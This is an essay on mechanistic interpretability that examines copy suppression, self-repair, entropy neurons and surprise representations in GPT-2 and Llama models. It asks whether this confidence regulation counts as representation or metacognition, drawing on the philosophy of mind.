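*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies L10H7, an attention head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small. The model's earlier layers often predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they promote "love". L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

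Suppose the logits are 4 for "love", 3 for "war" and 0 for a third token. If the head lowers "love" by 2, the probability of "love" falls from 0.72 to 0.26 and that of "war" rises from 0.27 to 0.71. The entropy rises only from 0.64 to 0.71 nats. The head has changed the top-ranked token, something entropy neurons rarely do.

A head can read a prediction more easily than a neuron can. It gives each earlier token a score,

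score = qᵀMk

where q is the residual stream vector at the current position, k is the vector at the earlier token, and M is a matrix of learned weights. A single neuron that responds positively to confident predictions of some tokens has to respond negatively to others. The head avoids this problem because M can give a high score whenever the predicted token and the earlier token match, whichever token it is. But the head can respond only to predictions of tokens that are already in the text.

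To test whether M works this way, McDougall and colleagues set q to the unembedding row of one token, which is roughly what the residual stream contains when the model favors that token. For k, they used each vocabulary token's input representation. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the token's own input representation scored highest. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching identical tokens, but the match was much weaker when the researchers also used the input representation for q. The head therefore attends to earlier tokens that the model is now predicting.

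They then computed the head's output when it attends to each token. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

These results come from the weights alone. To find out how much of the head's behavior on real text copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head's output. They kept only what came from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own logit. This reduced version preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the output distribution, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, but only 45 percent of its absolute effect on the loss. The same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, though L10H7 scored highest.

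The researchers also changed the prediction and observed how L10H7 responded. They used unfinished sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary then gives something to someone, so the next word should be "John". A few attention heads copy that name into the prediction. Ablating them made L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer, L11H10, suppress "John" less. Ablating L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more, because the copied token is then still in the prediction at the last layer.

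L10H7 also responds to something other than the prediction. When the researchers computed its attention from just the part of q that lies along each earlier token's unembedding row, they preserved only 25 percent of its effect. Another part of q also matters, but they don't know what it represents. In the John and Mary sentences, that part comes from the same heads that copy the name. So L10H7 seems to respond to both the predicted token and some other signal that accompanies copying. Entropy neurons may also respond to a signal that accompanies copying, the induction signal, but nobody has shown that they respond to the prediction as well.

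### Copy suppression and calibration

Attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small raises the output entropy, whereas most of the model's heads lower it. It also reduces overconfidence more than any other head. McDougall and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing the model's calibration curve with that of a model that is always certain. They also write that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. They probably reversed the two terms, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should increase it.

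These heads may affect calibration only as a side effect. Training might produce them because they reduce overconfidence, or because they correct earlier layers that copy too readily. Another possible reason, in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, is that the heads counteract a tendency to predict the current token again. This can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia models, which have separate matrices, also show copy suppression, though more weakly.

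L10H7 doesn't seem to detect whether the copied prediction is wrong. It lowers the average loss, but it worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, report something similar for heads that favor learned facts over false statements in the prompt. These heads suppress copying in general, so strengthening them can also suppress correct facts.

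### Compensation that doesn't require detecting an error

Ablating a component often does less damage than its contribution to the output would suggest, because the rest of the model changes in a way that partly makes up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found mechanisms for it that don't need later layers to detect and fix a fault in the provisional prediction, though they say they first assumed something like this.

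They measured each attention head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and computed

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

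The final normalization accounts for part of this. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head that affects only the final residual stream,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, measured relative to the average logit, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If the divisor also shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The normalization makes up for 0.19 of the missing 0.5 by enlarging all the logits, including those of wrong tokens.

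A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as what other components have written, so removing it tends to shorten the vector and shrink the divisor. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after the head. The divisor shrank on about 91 percent of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The rescaling that entropy neurons use can therefore produce compensation without any component responding to the error.

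The researchers estimate that the normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They calculated this share for each token and limited it to between 0 and 100 percent because the raw values were often extreme. They consider the estimate rough and note that it could partly mean that the normalization makes up for more than the head contributed in 30 percent of cases. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

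Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that usually lower the logit of a token that an earlier head has promoted. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases and doesn't need to detect that the head is missing.

These neurons respond to what earlier components wrote, which makes them more like L10H7 than the normalization is. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head made up for at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases tested. But different neurons compensate on different texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 percent of tokens. No specific set of neurons seems to be dedicated to repairing predictions.

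Rushing and Nanda also discuss the hypothesis that each layer refines the next-token prediction in the residual stream, which would lead us to expect self-repair. Some heads reduce their own contribution when a copy of their output is already in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda tested this on L21H1 in GPT-2 medium by adding the head's output to its input, and the more they added, the less the head promoted the correct token. But heads that perform basic tasks such as induction don't seem to show self-repair, so the hypothesis can't apply to every component.

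It's also unclear whether compensating heads respond to the prediction itself. In the John and Mary sentences, some backup heads begin to copy "John" when the usual copying heads are ablated. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the "John" unembedding direction from the signal between the two groups made little difference to most of the backup heads. These heads may instead be responding to a sign that copying has already happened.

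### What a model can learn from its own sampled tokens

The attention head L10H7 responds to a prediction while the model is still computing it. The final distribution, by contrast, affects later positions only through the token sampled from it. If the model can estimate how likely that token was, it has some information about its earlier distribution.

If a model gave a token a probability p, the token's surprise is S = −ln p. The average surprise of tokens sampled from the model's distribution is Σ p(−ln p), which is the output entropy H. One token's surprise isn't very informative about H. A token with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3 nats whether the model gave 0.9 to another token or spread its probability evenly over ten tokens. Over many samples, the average surprise would be about 0.33 nats for the first distribution and 2.3 nats for the second.

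The model receives the sampled token without its probability, so it has to estimate the probability from the text and from what it computed at earlier positions. G. and Lindsey found a representation of surprise at layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B. Attention heads up to that layer can't read what later layers computed at earlier positions, so the representation can't be a direct record of the final probability. An entropy neuron's adjustment changes how often the sampler picks unlikely tokens, but a single token carries little information about the adjustment.

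To see whether such a loop affects confidence, G. and Lindsey had the base model continue 20 web texts at each of several temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the output entropy stayed about the same throughout the text. At lower temperatures it fell as the text went on, and at a high temperature it rose. Sampling at a low temperature produces tokens that are less surprising than the model's own distribution implies. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83 nats, but tokens sampled at a temperature of 0.5 have an average surprise of 0.56 nats under the model's original probabilities. However, low-temperature text also tends to become repetitive, which could lower the entropy without any response to surprise.

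Their experiment with appended tokens, which kept the preceding text fixed, is better controlled. If H is the output entropy before the added token and H′ the entropy after it, the results roughly fit the line

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

where (S − H)/H is how much more surprising the token was than the model's entropy would suggest. If a were 0.2 and β were 0, a token with a surprise of 3 nats after a distribution with an entropy of 2 nats would raise the entropy by 10 percent. The sensitivity a was similar in all conditions. But β was close to zero on web text, both for the base model and for the instruct model (the version trained as an assistant), and strongly negative for the instruct model in chat format. There, the entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. The chat measurements come from the point where a reply begins, so β may be different later in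 a reply.

Appending an unlikely token also changes the text, and an odd word may itself make the continuation harder to predict. Steering, or pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, avoids this problem because it leaves the text unchanged. When G. and Lindsey steered layers 0 to 39 along the surprise curve, the output entropy changed by roughly the difference in surprise.

Steering along the curve for output entropy had far less effect. Over a range of 0.93 nats, the entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. Unlike the other experiment, this one covered only layers 4 to 20, but it used a stronger push relative to the distance from the average.

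The surprise representation might track how unusual a word is in general, rather than how unlikely this particular model found it. One result suggests that models respond to something specific to themselves. G. and Lindsey had five assistant models answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Every model had lower output entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion, though Llama's base model did not show it. But the gap might come from a model recognizing its own style rather than comparing each token with its earlier predictions, and G. and Lindsey leave open how much each contributes.

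Surprise also seems to play no part when the model reports on its own output. The researchers sometimes wrote the beginning of Llama's answer themselves and asked the model whether they had done so, and it could often tell. Its judgment changed when they replaced its stored activations for the user's question with those for a different question. Replacing only the parts of the activations along the entropy and surprise directions left the judgment unchanged, while replacing only the rest reproduced the full effect. So the internal signal that influences the model's confidence differs from the one its verbal report depends on.

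### Entropy neurons on the same measures

The table compares these cases with entropy neurons on what each one responds to, whether intervening on it changes behavior, and whether it concerns one token or the overall spread of the output distribution.

| Component | What it responds to | Result of intervening | One token or overall spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 in GPT-2 small | A predicted token that is already in the text, plus an unexplained signal | Ablating the heads that copy the token weakens suppression | One token |
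| Neurons that undo earlier heads | The output of heads that promote a token | Ablating the head makes them lower the token's logit less | One token |
| Final normalization | The length of the residual stream vector | Changing the length rescales all logits | Overall spread |
| Surprise representation in Llama-3.1-70B | How unexpected the latest token was | Steering it changes the output entropy | One token's probability, with an effect on overall spread |
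| Entropy representation in Llama-3.1-70B | How uncertain the next prediction is | Steering it barely changes the output entropy | Overall spread |
| Entropy neurons | A signal that comes partly from induction heads, and possibly the provisional distribution | Idling an induction head lowers their activity, and clipping neuron 2378 lowers the entropy | Overall spread |

L10H7 clearly responds to the model's prediction, though its effect on entropy may be incidental. Stolfo and colleagues show clearly that entropy neurons change the overall spread of the output distribution, but these neurons may respond only to something that accompanies a confident prediction.

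The weight test that worked for L10H7 won't work directly for an entropy neuron. L10H7 reads which token is predicted, and the unembedding matrix gives the direction for each token in advance. There is no such direction for the spread of the output distribution, so researchers would first have to find one in the layers before the neuron, as G. and Lindsey did with averages at layer 21, and then test whether the neuron's input weights line up with it.

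Steering could then test whether the neuron uses that signal. In Llama-3.1-70B, a researcher could locate entropy neurons in the last layer, steer the surprise representation and record how much their activations change. Repeating this with the final divisor held fixed would show how much of the change in output entropy depends on rescaling. If the neurons' activity followed surprise and the effect on entropy largely disappeared with a fixed divisor, the neurons would be a likely link between surprise and output entropy. That would be evidence that they respond to how the model's last prediction turned out, but not that they monitor the distribution they are about to change.

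## Whether a regulator's activity represents what it regulates

Showing that entropy neurons respond to the provisional distribution would not settle whether their activity represents it. Philosophers of cognitive science disagree about when a regulator represents what it regulates, and their standard example is the governor of a steam engine.

### The steam-engine governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine's flywheel turning at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the wheel speeds up, the arms swing out and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The wheel then slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

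In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor regulates the engine's speed without representing it. He contrasted the device with an imaginary computational governor that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a valve adjustment and makes it. Bechtel replied to van Gelder's arguments one by one in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

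Van Gelder noted that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that the word doesn't matter, because we understand why the mechanism works only when we see that the arm angle stands in for the speed. Van Gelder also said that correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but adds that the valve uses the angle as an indicator of the speed, as Watt intended.

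Van Gelder then denied that the arms' angle properly correlates with the speed, since the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel thinks a state can stand in for something even if it is late or somewhat wrong. Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the angle and the speed continually determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand in for something and also help to change it.

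Bechtel's replies seem to succeed for his sense of "representation", in which one thing stands in for another for a user's benefit. But he grants that the governor is not a very interesting case and calls its representations low-level. Much of the dispute is about how much to require of something before calling it a representation, and intuition won't settle that. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, cite Nicholas Shea's doubt that our intuitions about the content of such subpersonal states are reliable at all.

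The governor differs from an entropy neuron in ways that affect the argument. Van Gelder's deepest objection doesn't apply to a last-layer neuron, because the neuron never receives the effects of its own activity. On the other hand, the arm angle alone sets the valve, whereas an entropy neuron's activation doesn't determine the temperature by itself. Watt also built the arms to respond to speed, while nobody knows exactly what entropy neurons respond to. And even if Bechtel is right, the governor has only a first-order representation, since a flywheel's speed doesn't itself represent anything.

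### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a well-known paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The title seems to imply that if entropy neurons regulate the language model's confidence well, they must also model that confidence.

Conant and Ashby consider an outcome that depends on a system's state and a regulator's action. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, so they measure its quality by the entropy of the outcome over many occasions, which is a different quantity from a language model's output entropy. Suppose the best regulator sometimes responded to the same state with two actions that led to different outcomes. Always taking the action whose outcome is already more common would make outcomes more predictable overall, so the regulator could do better. All its actions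 in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators thus takes exactly one action in each state.

In this theorem, a regulator counts as a model of a system if its action is a function of the system's state. A heater that runs high in cold weather, low in mild weather and not at all in hot weather therefore counts as a model of the weather. The theorem covers only the regulator's actions, so it can't show that any one part inside the regulator represents the weather. It also applies only to optimal regulators, and nobody has shown that entropy neurons are optimal.

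Training rewards language models for a low average loss, not for predictable outcomes, but something similar holds for temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, the leading one is ahead by a logit gap g, and it is correct in a fraction a of such cases, where a is more than half. The average loss is lowest when the leading token's probability equals a, which gives a best temperature of

T = g / ln(a / (1 − a))

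With a gap of 6, the best temperature is about 2.0 if the leading token is right 95 percent of the time and about 7.1 if it is right 70 percent of the time. A component that always chose the best temperature would be a model of the gap and the reliability in Conant and Ashby's sense. But once training has fixed the weights, the text determines the gap, and a prediction's reliability depends on the kind of text it occurs in. A network could therefore learn to map features of the text directly to a temperature, without any internal state that represents the gap or the reliability.

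### Information and use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding proposed that a component of a language model represents a property if its activity carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activity could misrepresent the property. She ties these criteria to tests with probes, small classifiers that learn to read a property from a model's activations. Philosophers of mind have long used similar requirements, but nobody seems to have applied them systematically to entropy neurons.

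The easiest requirement for representation to meet is carrying information. The activation of neuron 2378 in GPT-2 small rises when a passage repeats, so it carries information about repetition and whatever usually accompanies repetition, including a peaked provisional output distribution.

But information can't show that a neuron represents the model's own state instead of the text. When a model runs, its weights are fixed, so the text determines both the neuron's activation n and the provisional distribution D. If I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, then

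I(n; D) ≤ I(n; text)

A theory on which a state represents whatever it carries the most information about could therefore never imply that the state represents the distribution rather than the text. Sebastián and Artiga argue more generally, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, that recent purely informational theories cannot account for representations of representations. They consider this a serious shortcoming because such representations help explain many cognitive abilities.

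On the view that Bechtel draws from Fred Dretske and others, a state that carries information about something represents it when another process uses the state because of that information, and when selection or design gave the state that function. William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that this standard counts too many things as representations. A gun's firing pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its function is to pass that event on to the cartridge. But calling the pin a representation of the trigger explains nothing about the gun, because the pin is only a relay. Ramsey therefore asks what a supposed representation does as a representation, apart from being a link in a causal chain. He calls this the job description challenge.

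Entropy neurons are vulnerable to this objection because only the final normalization and the unembedding could use their activity. Engineers included the normalization to make training more stable, and it doesn't respond to a neuron the way the governor's linkage responds to the arms. The unembedding is a slightly better candidate, because training shaped the directions that don't affect its output at the same time as the neurons that write to them.

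Because the normalization responds only to the vector's total length, the network may represent confidence, if it does at all, in the whole null-space part of the vector. A single neuron's activation would then be only part of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues similarly speculate that the model maintains one or more "global uncertainty directions" to adjust its overall confidence.

The clipping experiments show that the activity of neuron 2378 affects the loss, but not which information in the activity is useful. A researcher could test this by swapping the neuron's activations between pairs of tokens that are at the same stage of a repeat but have provisional distributions that differ in how peaked they are. If the swap raised the average loss, the activity must have contained useful information about the prediction itself. If the loss stayed the same, the useful information would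 be about the stage of the repeat or something correlated with it. No study seems to have done this.

### Four things the activity might represent

A representation must be able to be wrong, but it doesn't have to be right often. Bechtel reports an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who imagines a radiation leak detector that gives only false alarms because there is never a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks, because their function is to signal them. We can't say what would count as a false alarm from an entropy neuron until we say what the neuron's activity is supposed to represent.

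What a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it, so finding out what makes an entropy neuron fire doesn't fully settle whether it represents what it regulates. For example, some cells in a frog's retina fire when small, blob-like shapes move across their field of view. Bechtel explains that they count as bug detectors, not blob detectors, because the frog responds to their firing in ways that suit catching bugs.

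The table lists four things that the activity of a neuron like 2378 might represent, and what it would mean for the neuron to misfire in each case.

| Possible content | What it concerns | A misfire |
|---|---|---|
| The text repeats | The text | High activity where nothing has repeated |
| The model's copying heads are active | The model's processing | High activity while those heads are idle |
| The model's prediction is too peaked | The accuracy of another representation | High activity when the prediction is no more confident than it should be |
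| Flatten the distribution | An effect to bring about | High activity that leaves the distribution as it was or sharpens it |

On one reading, the neuron represents that the text repeats. This is first-order content, like that of the frog's cells. Stolfo and colleagues could have produced a false alarm when they put L5H1's average output during repeats into the first copy of a passage, but the entropy neurons hardly responded. Texts that almost repeat, such as two lists with the same format and different entries, might produce one. If the neuron fired strongly there, it would be misrepresenting the text as repeating.

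**The model's copying heads are active.** This content would be about the model without being higher-order. Bechtel gives a biological parallel. When the molecule ADP is available in a cell, it indicates that the cell needs more energy, and fermentation continues. This signal is about the cell's own condition, but it isn't higher-order because an energy shortage isn't a representation. Similarly, a signal that certain attention heads are active might carry no information about whether their output is accurate. On this reading, the weak response to L5H1's output in the first copy looks like a missed detection, if an output inserted by a researcher counts as activity.

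The neuron could represent that the model's prediction is too peaked. Only this reading makes the neuron's content higher-order, and it is the hardest to state precisely. In the two-token case, we can use the formula for the best temperature and define a prediction as too peaked when its best temperature is above 1. But that temperature depends on how often similar predictions are right, so we have to decide which predictions count as similar.

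In the repeated passages that Stolfo and colleagues built, the second copy matches the first exactly, so a prediction of the copied token can't be too confident. Yet neuron 2378 is very active in the second copy and makes the distribution much flatter. The neuron misfires on nearly every token if we count only these artificial texts, but its activity may be correct if we count ordinary texts, in which a repeat can break off at any point.

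If we instead counted exactly those training texts on which the neuron fires this strongly, there would be almost no room for error, because training tends to adjust the weights until the flattening is about right on average for those texts. A state that can't be wrong doesn't satisfy the third requirement. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that they have no precise definition of confidence and rely on rough proxies such as entropy.

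Pain and Mann distinguish a signal's descriptive relation to a state of the world from its directive relation to the effect it is supposed to help bring about. Indicative sentences are mainly descriptive, and imperative sentences are mainly directive. If an entropy neuron's activity is an instruction to flatten the output distribution, it can fail even though it can't be false. It fails, for example, when the residual stream vector points against the neuron's output weights, because more activity then sharpens the distribution at first.

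This reading fits how Gurnee and colleagues, who discovered entropy neurons, classify them. They call them "action" mechanisms, Anthropic's term for components that are better understood as carrying out an action than as purely extracting or representing a feature, and compare them to motor neurons. We can describe how a motor neuron makes a muscle contract without claiming that it represents the situation that calls for movement.

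The classification covers several other kinds of neuron, including some that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens and some that switch attention heads off. It is based on how the neurons affect later components, not on what their activity might represent. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the scores of years. These neurons fire far more often when the next token is a year, and the researchers suspect that they fire when a year is plausible but not certain. A component whose main job is to affect later components can therefore also carry information about the state of a prediction.

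The bare instruction needs the least evidence of the four, but it isn't clear that the neuron's activity could be an instruction without also being a description. Pain and Mann say that in simple systems the descriptive and directive aspects of a signal are tightly coupled. Signals that only direct, without being tied to particular circumstances, belong to more complex systems. Neuron 2378's activity is clearly tied to circumstances, so if it is a signal at all, it probably combines an instruction with a description. We still need to know what it describes.

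### The best argument for a higher-order content

Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a simple and widespread brain signal is metarepresentational, although people often regard metarepresentation as a particularly sophisticated achievement. His argument suggests that a single neuron representing the accuracy of another representation may be less unlikely than it seems.

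The signal comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain and helps an animal learn which actions pay off. Let V be the reward that the animal expects from an action and r the reward it receives. The signal is the difference between them,

δ = r − V

and the animal corrects its expectation by a fraction α of that difference:

V(new) = V + α·δ

If the animal expected 4 drops of juice and received 6, δ is 2. With α at 0.1, the expectation rises to 4.2, and after many such trials it approaches 6.

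According to this argument, the expectation V is a first-order representation, because it stands for the reward that an action brings and can be wrong. The size of δ matches how far V was from the reward received. The animal uses δ to correct V, and the correction works because of that match, so we can't explain why the animal's choices improve without mentioning it. A δ of 2 therefore represents the expectation as having been 2 drops too low, which makes δ a representation of a representation.

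Pain and Mann extend the argument to theories on which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives an error signal in return. They don't regard these theories as settled, but they think that if the brain does work this way, the error signals represent how inaccurate the predictions were.

For entropy neurons, the provisional distribution would take the place of V. It is an estimate of how the text will continue, and it can be wrong. An entropy neuron adjusts that estimate, and flattening it lowers the average loss only where it was too confident. When Gurnee and colleagues forced their entropy neuron to higher activations, the loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident. So repetition alone can't explain why training kept a neuron that flattens predictions during repeated text. A full explanation also has to mention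 that the model's predictions tend to be too peaked there, because flattening well-calibrated predictions would raise the average loss.

This version of the argument doesn't require the neuron to read the provisional distribution. The frog's cells respond to small moving shapes but still represent bugs, because the frog's response succeeds when the shape is a bug. By the same reasoning, a neuron that responds only to repetition could represent overconfidence, because flattening the distribution succeeds when the model is overconfident. The experiment that tests whether the neuron follows the prediction or the induction signal would then not be enough to refute the higher-order reading.

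### Explaining the signal without higher-order content

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kilograms too heavy on carpet, and the manufacturer adds a sensor that detects carpet and subtracts 2 from the reading. The correction works only because the scale would otherwise be wrong. But the scale's error on carpet is always the same, so the sensor only has to detect carpet. It seems unnecessary to say that the sensor represents the scale's inaccuracy.

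Entropy neurons may work the same way. If the copying heads are overconfident by about the same amount at a given stage of every repeat, their overconfidence is a fixed background condition, while the text varies from one token to the next. The neurons' activity could then represent "this repeat may break off here", and that content, together with a response learned in training, would explain why flattening the output distribution helps.

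Shea's case resists the same kind of explanation, in which δ represents only a fact about the world, that the reward was larger than usual. That explanation fails when V is wrong. Suppose the reward has always been 6 drops and an experimenter somehow lowers the animal's expectation to 4. The next reward of 6 drops produces a δ of 2. This signal would be false if it meant that the reward was larger than usual, but it is true if it means that the expectation was too low, and it leads to the right correction.

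A test like the one McDougall and colleagues ran for copy suppression would separate the two explanations for entropy neurons, since it changes the provisional distribution without changing the text. If the neuron's activity followed the distribution, the background-condition explanation would fail, because the activity would track differences in confidence that the text alone doesn't account for. Until someone runs such a test on entropy neurons, the first-order explanation remains at least as good as the higher-order one.

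The right description may also depend on what we want to explain. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues for pluralism about what gives a state its content, and Pain and Mann likewise think that different scientific practices need different notions of representation. To explain why training produced neuron 2378, we have to mention overconfidence, but to predict when it will fire on a new text, we may need to know only the stage of the repeat. Pluralism doesn't make both descriptions higher-order, though. If the stage of the repeat is enough to predict everything the neuron does, overconfidence may be part of the neuron's history and not the content of its activity.

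### The missing comparison with an outcome

Shea's signal includes the actual reward r, whereas an entropy neuron fires before the next token exists. It therefore can't represent how inaccurate a prediction turned out to be. The closest counterpart to δ in a language model occurs during training. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token t is

pₜ − yₜ

where pₜ is the token's probability and yₜ is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it didn't. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that doesn't come next, the result is 0.9, and the training program uses it to lower that token's score in similar situations. This quantity compares a prediction with an outcome and then helps to correct the component that made the prediction. If Shea's argument applies anywhere in a language model, it applies here. But the training program computes the comparison, and nothing computes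 it when the finished model runs.

While the model is running, Llama-3.1-70B's representation of input surprise is closer to δ than entropy neurons are, because it concerns a token that has already arrived. Shea's argument would fit this representation better, provided that the representation tracks the model's own earlier predictions.

The missing outcome doesn't rule out higher-order content altogether. A weather service might lower the chance of rain its computer forecasts because the forecast has been too high in similar conditions. Its staff have the forecast's accuracy in mind, although tomorrow's weather hasn't happened yet. But they keep a record of past forecasts and can consult it, revise it or notice that it no longer applies. An entropy neuron's only record of past errors is its fixed weights. If the copying heads became more reliable, for example because a researcher edited them,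 the neuron would keep flattening the output distribution as before unless the edit also changed its inputs.

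## Whether the regulation is metacognition or a higher-order state

Even if an entropy neuron tracks the provisional distribution, so that its activity varies with how peaked the model's prediction is, most theories of metacognition and of conscious states would require more, though they disagree about what.

### When the answer is already a probability

Nelson and Narens's monitoring and control seem the easiest features of metacognition to find in an entropy neuron. The neuron would receive information about the prediction and then change the prediction. But in their scheme, monitoring carries information from an object level to a meta-level that contains a model of the object level. So we also need a reason to place the neuron on the meta-level rather than in the process that makes the prediction.

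Learning a chapter and judging how well she has learned it are separate tasks for a student, who can do one well and the other badly. The two kinds of task are harder to separate in a language model because its answer is itself a set of probabilities. Just as a forecaster who lowers the chance of rain from 95 to 80 percent is still predicting the weather, a neuron that lowers the probability of "Smith" from 0.95 to 0.80 changes the model's estimate of how the text continues. The training loss scores that probability directly, so getting it right is part of the object-level task. An entropy neuron could simply be the last step in making a first-order prediction.

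Researchers usually test metacognition in language models by asking questions with right and wrong answers. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which builds on Nelson and Narens, separates a model's ability to produce a correct answer from its ability to monitor whether the answer is correct. A common measure of monitoring is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

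Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions. The logit gaps between its answer and the alternative are 6, 5 and 4, and only the answer with a gap of 5 is wrong. The AUROC is 0.5, because one of the two right answers has a larger gap than the wrong one and the other doesn't. Halving all three gaps lowers the model's confidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. Halving only the wrong answer's gap, to 2.5, raises the AUROC to 1.

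A neuron that flattened every prediction equally could improve calibration without improving monitoring. Tracking the provisional distribution wouldn't help monitoring either, at least with two possible answers. If the amount of flattening depends only on the gap between the two answers, and larger gaps stay larger afterward, the ranking of predictions by confidence doesn't change. To raise the AUROC, the neuron would need information about reliability that the gap doesn't contain.

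### Animals that skip hard questions

Philosophers have had a similar argument about animals. In experiments by the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues, monkeys judged whether a pattern on a screen was dense or sparse. A correct answer earned food, a wrong one brought a delay, and a third response let the monkey skip the trial. The monkeys skipped mostly when the pattern was close to the boundary between dense and sparse, much as people do.

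Peter Carruthers argues in *Meta-Cognition in Animals* (2008) that the strength of the monkey's beliefs can explain this behavior, without supposing that the monkey represents its own uncertainty. Suppose the food is worth 1 to the monkey, the delay −1 and skipping 0.2. If the monkey believes to degree 0.9 that the pattern is dense, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so it answers. If the degree is 0.55, answering is worth only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so it skips. The calculation uses the strength of a belief about the pattern and doesn't require a belief about that belief. Carruthers also suggests a gatekeeping mechanism that holds off action when competing plans are nearly equal in strength and prompts the animal to look for more information.

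An entropy neuron that tracked the provisional distribution would resemble this gatekeeper, because it would respond to how far one token was ahead of the others and change what the model was likely to do. Carruthers could accept all the evidence of tracking and still hold that every state involved is first-order. Only one of the four contents the activity might have is higher-order, and tracking alone doesn't show that the activity has that one.

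The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that metacognition need not consist of representations of one's own representations. In *Metacognition and Metarepresentation* (2007), she treats it as predicting and evaluating one's own mental states for their cognitive adequacy, which people can do during a task without thinking about their mind as such. For example, a person trying to recall a name may feel that it is about to come and keep trying.

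Proust argues that metacognition differs from metarepresentation. We can nest metarepresentations without limit, as in "I believe that she believes that I am late," and use them in any inference. Metacognition has neither property, but it has a close causal connection to the process it regulates, and metarepresentation need not have one.

Entropy neurons fit Proust's account better than the metarepresentational one. Nothing in the network draws inferences from an entropy neuron's activity, and on our supposition the same unit would detect the state of the prediction and adjust it. But Proust's account also requires sensitivity to the prediction's adequacy. How peaked a prediction is doesn't show whether it is good enough, so the neuron would also have to be sensitive to the prediction's reliability, and nobody has shown this for entropy neurons. The person recalling a name can also respond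 to the feeling by trying again, asking someone or giving up, whereas an entropy neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation.

### Certainty about a token and confidence in a choice

Psychologists who study metacognition usually ask people to make a decision and then rate their confidence in it. Researchers also say that entropy neurons regulate confidence, but they mean something different by the word.

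Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016), in *Confidence and Certainty*, propose using "confidence" only for the probability that a choice is correct:

confidence = p(choice is correct | choice, evidence)

They use "certainty" for other probabilistic information, such as how precisely a brain encodes the tilt of a line. An observer can be fairly certain of the tilt without having decided anything.

Output entropy resembles certainty. It describes the distribution over a variable, the next token, and an entropy neuron changes it before the decoding program picks a token. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 0.6. If one other token has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If 40 other tokens share it equally, the entropy is 2.15 nats. In both cases, a program that always picks the leading token has a confidence of 0.6 in its choice, assuming the model is well calibrated.

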